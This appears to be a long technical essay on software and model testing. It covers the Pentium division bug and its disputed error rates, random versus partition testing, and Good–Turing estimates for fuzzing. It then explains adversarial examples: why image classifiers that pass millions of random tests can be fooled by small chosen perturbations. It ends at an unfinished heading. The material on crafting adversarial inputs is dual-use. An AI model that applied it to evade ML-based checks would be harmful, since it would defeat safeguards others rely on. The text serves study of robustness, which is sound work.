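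Intel blamed a script that left the entries out when loading the table into the chip's design. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table from the transistors under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. The gaps match a mathematical mistake. The designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by 1/8 to allow for rounding, and they seem to have wrongly lowered the top boundary too. Shirriff therefore suspects that the error came from the program that generated the table.

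Each division reads the table 34 times. If every entry were equally likely to be read, about one division in twelve would go wrong. But Edelman proves that the chip can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and that this is unlikely. The chip stores the remainder as two numbers, a sum and a set of postponed carries, and both must contain runs of ones in the right places at the same time.

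This can happen only with certain divisors. Written in binary and scaled to lie between 1 and 2, the divisor must begin with 1.0001, 1.0100, 1.0111, 1.1010 or 1.1101, and the next six bits must all be ones. Five in 1,024 random divisors meet that condition. The numerator must also match the divisor, and a random numerator does so on average about once in 44 million.

Divisors that begin this way lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or one of those numbers times a power of two. One example is 3,145,727, which is one less than 3 × 2²⁰. Gwennap suggests it as a test in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, a contemporary analysis for the newsletter *Microprocessor Report*. Dividing 4,195,835 by this number and then multiplying the result by it should return 4,195,835, but a faulty Pentium returns 4,195,579. This is close to the largest error possible, because the first eight digits in base 4 are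 always correct.

### Tests that could have found it

Plain random testing can find this bug. According to *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005), 9 billion divisions take a Pentium 75 minutes of division time. By the rule of three, just under four hours of random divisions would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one error, not counting the time to check the answers. Intel's own testers found the bug in mid-1994, after the chip had gone on sale. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, found it independently that autumn when the reciprocal of 824,633,702,441 (slightly below 3 × 2³⁸) came out wrong.

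A directed test could have found the flaw faster. Edelman describes a tester by William Kahan that concentrates on numbers at and near the boundaries between regions of the table. Tim Coe, a designer of floating-point hardware, reconstructed Intel's algorithm from a list of failing reciprocals and simulated it. The simulation led him to the division by 3,145,727, whose error is far larger than the one Nicely had found. Errors as early as the fourth or fifth significant digit occur in only 1.3 of every 100 billion random divisions.

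However, Pratt points out a weakness in tests that people design from their understanding of a system. Such tests often aim to exercise every component at least once, but testers who believe that five table entries are unreachable will not write tests for them and so will miss the bug. Random inputs do not depend on that belief, and neither did Intel's repair. According to Shirriff, Intel filled every unused entry with 2, which also made the table's circuit about a third smaller.

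### One chip, many error rates

Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely in both numbers, which gives one error in 9 billion divisions. It also assumed that a spreadsheet user performs 1,000 divisions a day, and concluded that such a user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. (Nine million days is closer to 25,000 years, but nothing depends on the difference.)

IBM Research (1994) objected that numbers in spreadsheets do not look like random bits. A computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 displays 3 but stores a slightly smaller number, because neither 4.1 nor 1.1 has an exact binary form. IBM's researchers added and subtracted ten random amounts of money, such as $3.47, and looked for results that began with one of the five dangerous patterns followed by 32 ones. This happened 188 times in 100,000, compared with about once in 14 billion for random bit patterns.

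For their overall estimate, they assumed that one divisor in 1,000 was dangerous and that one numerator in 100,000 would produce an error with such a divisor. Multiplying the two gives one error in 100 million divisions. They also assumed that a user's computer calculates continuously for 15 minutes a day, performing 4.2 million divisions. At that rate, an error would occur about once every 24 days.

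Most of the gap between 24 days and 27,000 years comes from the number of divisions, which differs by a factor of 4,200, while the error rates differ by a factor of 90. Gwennap objects to the higher count, 4.2 million, because a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates. The bug is deterministic, so a division that came out right once will come out right every time, and few of the 4.2 million would be new chances for an error. Gwennap also faults IBM for ignoring whole numbers, which are very common. Small ones, stored exactly, cannot trigger the bug, although large ones such as 3,145,727 can. Gwennap regards IBM's error rate of one in 100 million as an extreme upper bound, and notes that IBM sold a competing processor.

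In Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Pratt explained that Intel had assumed random data, whereas Pratt and IBM had assumed random programs. Pratt wrote one such program, which started with a database containing only the number 1, repeatedly added, subtracted, multiplied and divided numbers from the database, and stored the results. Of about 50 million divisions, 12 went wrong, or one in 4 million. Some of the errors then spread. Later a thirteenth division went wrong, and its result soon combined with a number derived from the fifth wrong division. A burst of about 1,700 further errors followed, without any new division going wrong.

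Pratt found much higher error rates for "bruised integers", numbers slightly below a whole number. When Pratt chose two whole numbers from 1 to 100 at random, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided one by the other, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. For example, 4.999999 divided by 14.999999 is about 0.33333329, but the Pentium gave 0.333329.

| Numbers divided | Wrong divisions | Source |
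|---|---|---|
| Random bit patterns | 1 in 9 billion | Intel, confirmed by Pratt |
| Assumed spreadsheet arithmetic | 1 in 100 million | IBM Research |
| Results of random arithmetic starting from 1 | 1 in 4 million | Pratt |
| Divisors very slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | Coe's estimate, in Gwennap |
| Whole numbers up to 100, less a millionth | 1 in 400, counting only errors above one in a million | Pratt |

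All these rates are for the same chip, with the same five bad entries. They differ by a factor of more than 20 million because the input distributions differ. The fault in Intel's estimate was its choice of distribution, not the number of samples. Coe complained that one in 9 billion was both the most flattering fact about the bug and the only one Intel had released.

IBM's distribution was artificial too. Neither company had a record of the divisions that people actually performed, and Edelman thinks it may be infeasible to evaluate the risk to users. The limited evidence from real use favors Intel. The makers of the mathematical program Mathematica report in *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) that their large set of routine tests never triggered the bug by chance, and that no user had reported encountering it in actual work. Shirriff, who mostly agrees with Intel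 about the risk, knows of nobody except Nicely who noticed it in use. But the chip gave no warning of errors, and more than 80% of them fell beyond the sixth digit, so people may have encountered the bug without noticing.

Although failing pairs of numbers were rare, once one was public, anyone with a spreadsheet could use it to produce the failure every time. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, thought this was why the outcry was so large.

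### Random tests against partitions

In 1984, ten years before the Pentium affair, Duran and Ntafos compared random testing of software with a more systematic method called partition testing. A partition tester groups the possible inputs into classes, so that the program should treat all the inputs in a class alike, and then tries one or more from each class. The classes might correspond to features in the specification or to paths through the code. They found a surprisingly small difference between the two methods' performance.

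*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) sets out and extends the comparison between partition testing and random testing. Suppose the inputs are divided into K classes, a random input falls in class i with probability pᵢ, and a fraction θᵢ of the inputs in that class fail. One test from each class finds at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θ_K). K random tests find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ᴷ, where θ is the overall failure rate, the sum of all the pᵢθᵢ.

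If inputs fall into 100 equally likely classes and one input in 1,000 fails, partition testing does best when all the failures are in one class. One tenth of the inputs in that class then fail, so testing one input from each class has a 10% chance of finding a failure, compared with 9.5% for 100 random tests. The gap is widest when there are 1,000 classes and every input in one of them fails. Partition testing is then certain to find a failure, while 1,000 random tests have a 63% chance. In this simple model, random testing is always at least 63% as effective as partition testing.

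Duran and Ntafos used a more varied model with 25 or 50 classes of random sizes. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. With 25 classes, 32 random tests were as effective on average as one test per class. Random testing is therefore more cost-effective if working out the classes adds more than 28% to the cost of each test. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, their failure rates and the number of tests in each. Random testing was always less effective than partition testing, but always at least 80% as effective.

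Hamlet and Taylor acknowledge that these simulated programs fail on about 4% of inputs, far more often than released software should. They also tried models in which random inputs seldom hit the classes with high failure rates. Partition testing had a larger advantage in these models, sometimes a clear one. They concluded that its value comes from knowing where failures are likely, and that merely dividing the inputs into classes adds little. They regard partition testing as the only approach to catastrophic failures too rare to show up before release.

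### When the directed test costs more

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, worked out how much longer a systematic test can take than a random one before random testing becomes more efficient. They divided the inputs into k classes, so that within each class either every input fails or none does. Their ideal systematic tester tries exactly one input from each class, taking the classes in random order. Each systematic test takes c units of time, including the time to analyse the program. A random test takes one unit but may land in a class already tried. They measure progress by the share of all inputs that lie in classes tried so far.

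With 100 classes of equal size and c = 2, the systematic tester covers 40% of the inputs in 80 units of time. In the same time, the random tester runs 80 tests and covers 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. After 160 units both have covered 80%. After 200 the systematic tester has finished, and the random tester has covered 87% and needs about 460 units in total to reach 99%. Random testing starts faster but slows down as more of its tests fall in classes it has already covered.

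Böhme and Paul show that, for a target share x of at least 63%, the systematic tester is less efficient than the random one if c is above 1/(e·x(1 − x)), where e ≈ 2.718. At x = 90%, this limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds to be worthwhile.

The limit holds for classes of any size. The probability that n random tests all miss a class of probability q is about exp(−nq), so the class adds about q·exp(−nq) to the uncovered share. This is at most 1/(en), reached when q = 1/n. The k classes therefore leave at most k/(en) uncovered, and random testing needs at most k/(e(1 − x)) tests to reach the target. The systematic tester needs xk tests, each of which counts as c random tests. Setting the two totals equal gives the limit. The true break-even value of c is often lower, and for equal classes and a 90% target it is 2.6.

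The result favors random testing when the target is moderate. The limit rises to 37 at a target of 99%, 368 at 99.9%, and about 368,000 at 99.9999%. A rare failure can also justify a directed test that takes far longer than a random one. For the Pentium, a set of 2,048 tests, each designed to reach a different entry of the table, would include five that expose the bug. That is about one in 410, compared with one in 9 billion random divisions. Each directed test could take about 20 million times as long as a random division and still find the bug sooner on average. This assumes that the tester knows how to reach every entry, including the five that the designers may have thought unreachable.

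Larger programs, by contrast, tend to favor random testing. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, the 2014 conference version of the same research, adds that analysis usually takes longer for larger programs. If that time keeps rising with program size, random testing is generally more efficient for a given target once programs are large enough. Böhme and Paul recommend starting with random tests and switching to the systematic method when it is expected to discover more per unit of time.

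Their comparison excludes methods that search for a single failing input, because an unsuccessful search establishes no degree of confidence. The comparison therefore does not show that random testing beats adversarial search, which can use feedback from one test to choose the next.

### What the next random test might reveal

Calculating the uncovered share in this model requires knowing the classes and their sizes. Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, estimates that share from the test results alone. Böhme later applied the method to fuzzing, in which a computer generates huge numbers of inputs for a program and checks for crashes and other faults.

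Suppose each run belongs to one kind, such as the path it takes through the code. If f₁ kinds have appeared exactly once in n runs, the estimated probability that the next run will be of a new kind is f₁/n. The runs are independent draws from one distribution, so any of them could equally well have come last. The last run is of a new kind only if no other run shares its kind, which is true of f₁ of the n runs. On average, f₁/n therefore equals the probability that the nth run is of a new kind, and the probability for the next run is no higher.

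For example, suppose a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs without a crash, and 50 paths have each appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 50 in 10 million, or 5 in a million. If every crash would count as a new path, the chance that the next input crashes the program is at most about 5 in a million.

For crashes alone, the 3/n bound is tighter in this example, at 0.3 in a million. Good–Turing estimation is more useful when the tester has already found several failures and wants to know how likely the next run is to reveal a new kind. It also shows when more fuzzing of the same sort is unlikely to reveal much. The 2026 bound by Li and colleagues, described earlier, serves a similar purpose for AI agents.

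The ratio f₁/n is an estimate, and a guarantee would need an added margin for chance. If no kind has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, but unseen kinds may still remain. A low value also does not show that the familiar kinds are free of faults. Two inputs can follow the same path while only one gives a wrong answer, and a tester who cannot recognise that answer as wrong will not count it as something new. Because the ratio estimates the total probability of everything unseen, it does not distinguish one serious fault from a thousand trivial ones.

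Many modern fuzzers violate the assumption of a fixed distribution. They keep inputs that reach new code and alter them to generate more, so each discovery changes which inputs they try next. A fault that was very unlikely to be found at the start can become much more likely to be found later, and f₁/n can then understate the chance of finding something new.

Even with a fixed distribution, the estimate applies only to inputs from that distribution. If a million random divisions on a faulty Pentium all come out right, and results are classed only as "right" or "wrong", the estimated chance of something new is zero. This is nearly correct for the next random division, where the true chance is about one in 9 billion. But one in 400 divisions of bruised integers would go wrong.

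## A classifier that made no error on 20 million random inputs

The Pentium's error rate depended on which numbers a tester fed it, so a better distribution would have exposed the fault sooner. But random tests can miss failures even when they use the right distribution. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a classification problem simple enough that they knew its distribution precisely. Their network made no mistakes on 20 million random inputs, yet a directed search found misclassified inputs close to ordinary ones.

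"Adversarial Spheres" investigates the cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Researchers had known since 2013 that image classifiers make these errors. The cause is hard to study with photographs because their distribution is unknown and nobody can say exactly where one class ends and another begins.

### Two spheres

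The inputs are points in 500 dimensions. Half lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier must decide which sphere a point belongs to. Measuring the length of the input is enough to classify it perfectly. Sampling is also easy, because rescaling a standard normal vector to length 1 or 1.3 makes every point on the corresponding sphere equally likely.

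Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate was below 1.5 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

Their search started from a random point and moved it, step by step, in the direction that most increased the network's loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. After each step they rescaled the point to its original length. This kept it on the same sphere, so the correct answer never changed and the point remained one that random sampling could have produced. On the inner sphere, the errors the search found were on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The search does not always find the nearest error, so the average distance to the nearest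 error may be smaller than 0.18.

The chance that a random point on the unit sphere lands within 0.18 of a given one is less than 1 in 10³⁷⁰.

The network also appears accurate on a random two-dimensional slice, where its boundary is close to a circle midway between the spheres. On a slice through an error found by a longer search, the boundary is badly warped, and the network assigns some points of length greater than 2 to the inner sphere with high confidence. On a slice through two such errors, it misclassifies the entire circle where the slice meets the outer sphere, but the region around that circle is a tiny part of a sphere in 500 dimensions.

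The effect appeared only in high dimensions. In two dimensions, a network trained on 100 points made no errors. In tests with 10 to 90 dimensions, the networks improved until the search could no longer find any errors, though some may have remained. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7.

### A network whose errors can be computed

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose hidden units square their inputs. For a suitably rotated set of coordinates z₁, …, z₅₀₀, this network computes the sum

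α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer sphere" when the sum exceeds 1. It is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. If one coefficient is above 1, the network misclassifies the point of length 1 along that axis. If one is below 0.59, it misclassifies the point of length 1.3.

With an unlimited supply of training points, the network learned all 500 coefficients correctly and had no errors anywhere. With a million training points, it again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were wrong and its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. The last two figures come from the paper's main text; a caption gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹.

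A hypothetical example shows how so many wrong coefficients can give right answers. Suppose 250 coefficients equal 0.5 and the other 250 equal 1.1, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point of length 1 has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so its sum is about 0.8, well below 1. An error requires more than five sixths of the squared length to be in the second group, and the probability of that is below 10⁻³¹. But rotating a typical point by 21 degrees towards the second group causes an error. This rotation moves the point by only 0.36, while two random points are usually about 1.41 apart.

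The estimate of 10⁻²⁰ is only rough, because the normal approximation behind it is crude this far into the tail. In the invented case, the same approximation gives about 10⁻¹⁸, which is more than ten trillion times too high. Either way, no feasible number of random tests would find such errors.

Training does not necessarily remove such rare errors. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with every coefficient correct and continued training it. Training reduced the average loss, to which errors this rare contribute almost nothing. But the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again.

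### Why rare errors can be close to everything

The main theorem in the paper limits how far a random point can be, on average, from the nearest error. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal number exceeds with probability μ. The bound holds for any classifier, however it was trained.

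A spherical cap is the piece of a sphere that a single flat cut removes. Of all error sets with the same area, it keeps errors farthest from the average point. The region within some distance ε of an error spreads outwards from the edge of the error set, so it grows most slowly when the set has the least edge for its area. An isoperimetric theorem shows that this shape is a cap on a sphere, just as it is a disc on a flat sheet. Breaking a cap into pieces or stretching it lengthens the edge and brings errors closer to the average point. The cap has the same role here as the half-space has for normal inputs.

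In high dimensions, a cap of moderate probability extends almost to the equator. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. A cap containing 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 0.10. Most points lie very near the equator, so their average distance to the cap is also about 0.10. For an error rate of one in 10 million, the cap begins 5.20 standard deviations from the equator, and the distance is 0.23. To double the distance allowed at a 1% error rate, the error rate must fall by a factor of 6,000, to about 1.6 in a million.

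The two-layer network's average distance of 0.18 is within this bound, but its errors cannot form a single cap. A cap at that distance would contain about 3 in 100,000 points, and 10 million random draws would have hit it nearly 300 times. The errors must be much rarer than that and spread around the sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues compared 60 networks of three designs, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, with the theoretical limit. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure with a million samples, the average distance to an error was close to the largest possible, so these networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed. The theorem does not make errors inevitable, because it sets no limit when the error rate μ is zero, as it was for the quadratic network trained on unlimited data.

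### Are perfect classifiers vulnerable too?

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to classifiers that make no errors on ordinary inputs. It counts an input as vulnerable if a change of at most ε makes the classifier assign it to a different class.

The proof for the sphere starts with a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the surface. The other classes cover at least half, and in high dimension almost every point is close to any set that large. At most a fraction 0.63 exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere is farther than ε from the other classes. For n = 500 and ε = 0.2, this is 3 in 100,000. If inputs from the class are never more than V times as dense as a uniform distribution, at most V times this fraction of them are farther than ε from the other classes. With V = 1,000, at least 97% of inputs from the class are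 either already misclassified or within ε of a point that the classifier assigns to another class.

The conclusion depends heavily on V. If V is 35,000, the bound guarantees nothing. The same issue arises for images, which lie in a cube because each pixel value is a coordinate between 0 and 1. The safe fraction of a class is at most U exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the greatest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution. This formula includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). The diagonal of the cube grows as √n, but the formula does not contain n. If U stayed bounded as n grew, almost every image would become vulnerable to changes that were tiny relative to its size.

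But real images of one class occupy an extremely small part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated this volume by fitting a box around each class, aligned with the class's main directions of variation. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, which each contain 3,072 numbers, the average result implies a volume of roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁷⁰. The density must then reach at least 10¹⁰⁷⁰ somewhere, so the theorem guarantees nothing for changes shorter than about 28, which is half the cube's diagonal of 55.

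These estimates are rough because each class had only 300 original photographs, which the researchers cropped, rotated and otherwise altered to make more. More photographs would probably give larger boxes, but their volume would have to be more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large for the theorem to imply anything about a change of length 3.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier exists only if at least one class is localized in this way, with nearly all its probability in an exponentially small volume. A robust classifier does exist if the classes are also well separated, but localization alone does not guarantee one because two classes could occupy the same small region.

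In one of their examples, the data lie on a sphere. The first class lies within 0.1 of a pole and becomes denser towards it, while the second is spread evenly over the rest. A flat cut separates the classes, and a change of 0.01 can move across it only about a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't apply because the density at the pole is infinite. It is harder to establish whether photographs are separated well enough for robust classification, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable to check. Pal and colleagues point to human vision as evidence that robust classification of natural images is possible.

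### Measuring the limit on real images

Gilmer and colleagues also asked how far from the data a set of errors could be on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Unlike points on a sphere, the digits vary much more in some directions than in others. A half-space along the direction of greatest variation contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to it was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. Another network, trained on adversarial examples, had an average distance of about 5.0, although its error rate was twice as high. On the spheres, the distance could have increased this much only if the error rate had fallen.

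Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a more general method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They look for a region that contains a given share of the images but has as few other images as possible within reach of an allowed change. When the change to each pixel is limited, they cover dense clusters of training images with boxes and treat everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then estimate how vulnerable a classifier with those errors would be from the share of separate test images that are in the region or within reach of it.

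The table compares these regions with classifiers that were trained to resist attacks and have similar ordinary error rates. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Images | Allowed change | Vulnerable share, best region found | Vulnerable share, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 at each pixel | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | total length 1.5 | 2.1% | 20% |
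| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 at each pixel | 29.2% | 53.0% |

In the first case, the trained classifier was close to the best result found. In the other two, the geometry of the images allowed much more robustness than the classifiers achieved. A better region could only widen this gap, and Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found one in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For CIFAR-10 with an error rate of about 5%, a half-space left fewer than 7% of images vulnerable, compared with about 18% under the earlier method. They concluded that concentration of measure is not the main cause of adversarial examples on the datasets they tested.

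This shows that geometry alone does not force classifiers to be so vulnerable, but not that anyone can train a classifier whose errors fall where they cause the least vulnerability. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the calculation ignores the labels. If the data form two normal clusters, for example, the error region that causes the least vulnerability lies on the far side of one cluster, where any sensible classifier would be right. Real classifiers tend to make errors near the boundary between classes.

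Zhang and Evans therefore used a version of CIFAR-10 in which several people had labelled each test image, and considered only error regions where the labels were about as uncertain as those of images that leading classifiers get wrong. Their estimate of the best achievable robustness was well below the earlier ones. They suggest that ambiguous images explain more of the remaining vulnerability than concentration does. Their limit is more realistic, but it assumes that future classifiers will keep making errors on similarly ambiguous images.

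### Does higher resolution make images easier to attack?

To vary dimension without changing content, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that the length of the change needed to fool the best possible classifier grows in proportion to the length of the image, so doubling the image's width doubles both. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool as the digits grew, which they attribute to weak training. Networks trained on adversarial examples followed the predicted doubling.

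Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged images of digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Dimension could not explain this, so they suggest that the cause is the greater variety within each class of photographs.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of resolution on a larger scale, with 192 networks and three image collections at sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it normally classified correctly. As resolution increased, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated images. Attacks became easier even though the classes were too localized for the inevitability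 theorems to apply. The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

A simple argument suggests that the networks, rather than the higher resolution itself, cause at least some of the extra vulnerability. A 256 × 256 image could be shrunk to 64 × 64 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, then given to the network trained on small images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker should need a change at least as large as for the small image. In the experiments, attacks on the networks trained on 256 × 256 images needed only between a quarter and an eleventh as much change. Shrinking the images would, however, lose some accuracy on tasks that depend on fine detail.

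Even if the distribution of images is not the cause, geometry may still matter through the regions that a network assigns to each class. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere theorems probably do not explain practical adversarial examples by themselves. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the same branch of geometry to study networks with random weights, whose vulnerability cannot come from training.

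Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, 2026) attribute adversarial examples to the shape of the regions that trained networks assign to each class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they started from random noise and changed it until the network was at least 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class. The resulting images varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. If a region extends in nearly every direction, almost any image is likely to be near it.

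Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had lower-dimensional class regions, which were also farther from random noise. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions. The correlation is clear, but the measurements of dimension and distance are not independent. The procedure starts from noise and stops as soon as it enters the region. A region close to every starting point will produce images almost as varied as the noise, so its measured dimension will be high simply because it is near. The comparison therefore does not establish that high dimension causes the vulnerability.

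## Image classifiers under random noise and under chosen perturbations

Random noise rarely changes an image classifier's answer, even when it visibly spoils the photograph, but a deliberately computed change can alter the answer while being too small to see. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, quotes an early conjecture that these failures are extremely improbable and yet lie near virtually every test image. Both properties already hold in the simple case where the classifier fails on every input beyond a plane. This case also gives a first estimate of how much larger a random change must be than a computed one to cause a failure.

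### The √d law

Suppose an image consists of d numbers, and the boundary of its class is flat near it, at distance r. The shortest chosen change that reaches the boundary goes straight towards it and has length r. A random direction is mostly parallel to the boundary. We can draw one by dividing a standard normal vector by its length, which is very close to √d by concentration of measure. Its component towards the boundary is then about z/√d, where z is a standard normal number. If we can step forwards or backwards, a step of length t can bring us t|z|/√d closer to the boundary, so we reach it when t = r√d/|z|. Since |z| is usually around 1, the random change must be about √d times as long as the shortest chosen one.

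A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so √d is about 388. The required step is more than 575 times r in half of all random directions, and less than 198 times r in only one in twenty. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a chosen change of length 1, spread evenly, alters each number by 0.0026, less than the gap between adjacent levels on the usual 256-level scale. Random noise of length 388 alters each number by about 1, the whole range from black to white.

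Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this law and a version for noise that is only partly random. If the search for the shortest change that fools the classifier is limited to a random m-dimensional subspace, the factor is √(d/m) instead of the √d for fully random noise. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest unrestricted one, and that change may still be invisible.

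They tested the formula on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. For subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the formula predicts a factor of 10. The measured factor was 10.4 for both ImageNet networks (ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), 10.5 for a digit classifier and 11.0 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. For a single random direction, they give only an illustration, in which the network classifies a cauliflower as an artichoke once the noise is plainly visible.

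### Where curvature changes the result

A random step of length r√d travels a long way sideways, so even a slight bend in the boundary matters. A boundary with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about t²/(2R) over a sideways distance t. At t = r√d the departure is about r²d/(2R), which reaches r when R falls to rd/2. Fawzi and colleagues therefore prove the law only for boundaries whose radius of curvature is at least 5d/m times r. For a single random direction (m = 1) in a 224 × 224 image, that minimum radius is more than 750,000 times r.

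How well random noise does compared with an attack depends on which way the boundary bends. If the boundary wraps around the image like a sphere, it is equally far away in every direction, so random noise does as well as an attack. If the failure region is a small ball or a thin spike, random noise may miss it however large the noise is. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure curvature in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked almost flat except where the boundaries of several classes met. The slices satisfied the curvature condition for subspaces of about 150 dimensions, a thousandth of the total, but random noise corresponds to a subspace of one dimension.

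### Why a safety margin hides the failures

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain the pattern with two balls. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between them. In high dimension, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre, so nearly every point is about ε from the boundary, on the correct side. The classifier is therefore almost always right even when ε is small and the balls overlap heavily, but a chosen perturbation slightly longer than ε makes it misclassify almost any input.

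Random changes rarely cause errors. With ε = 0.05, uniformly filled balls and the dimension of a 224 × 224 image, the formula implies that a random change of length up to 2.5, fifty times ε, has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of causing an error.

The gap between typical inputs and the boundary hides the weakness from random tests. Sutton and colleagues show this by replacing the balls with two half-balls whose flat faces touch. A typical point then lies only about 1/√d from the boundary, the same order as the distance that random noise covers in that direction. Random tests therefore find errors at a rate that does not vanish as d grows. With any fixed gap between the faces, the rate falls exponentially with d. A margin is normally good for a classifier, but here it also prevents random tests from showing how thin it is.

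They then counted failures in real networks. For each image that a simple gradient attack could fool, they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball several times as large as the successful attack and recorded whether any changed the network's answer. The figures below are for test images, and those for the three smaller collections are medians over networks that each separate two classes.

| Images | Numbers per image | Attack succeeds | Noise up to 5 times as long | Noise up to 10 times as long |
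|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 5.1% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94% | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | not tested | 1.4% |

The percentages for noise are shares of the images that the attack fooled, and an image counts if the network misclassifies it in at least one of 2,000 random draws. The drop for ImageNet fits the theory, although the ImageNet networks also differ from the others in design and in having 1,000 classes.

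A flat decision boundary can explain why random noise rarely changes a classifier's output, but it explains the exceptions less well. Sutton and colleagues' formula gives a probability of at most ½(1 − 1/k²)^(d/2) that noise up to k times as long as the distance to a flat boundary will cross it. For ImageNet and k = 10, that is below 10⁻³²⁸, yet 2,000 draws produced at least one crossing for 2.5% of the images. The attack used to estimate the distance tried only one direction per image, so it may have overestimated the distance, but the estimate would have to be at least ten times too large for the formula to predict even one crossing in 2,000 draws. Boundaries that bend towards the image probably account for some of these cases.

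Kůrková extends the theory to the bent boundaries of networks made of ReLU units, a common type that passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network with n such units divides the input space into pieces with at most n flat faces each, and its answer is constant on each piece. A random change of length r leaves the piece with probability at most n·exp(−a²d/2r²), where a is the distance to the nearest face. This bound shrinks exponentially with the dimension d and grows only in proportion to the number of units. For a million units and 150,528 dimensions, it is below 1 when a is more than 1.4% of r. Most faces are not class boundaries, though, and in a large trained network the nearest face may well be much closer than that.

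### Between random noise and the attack direction

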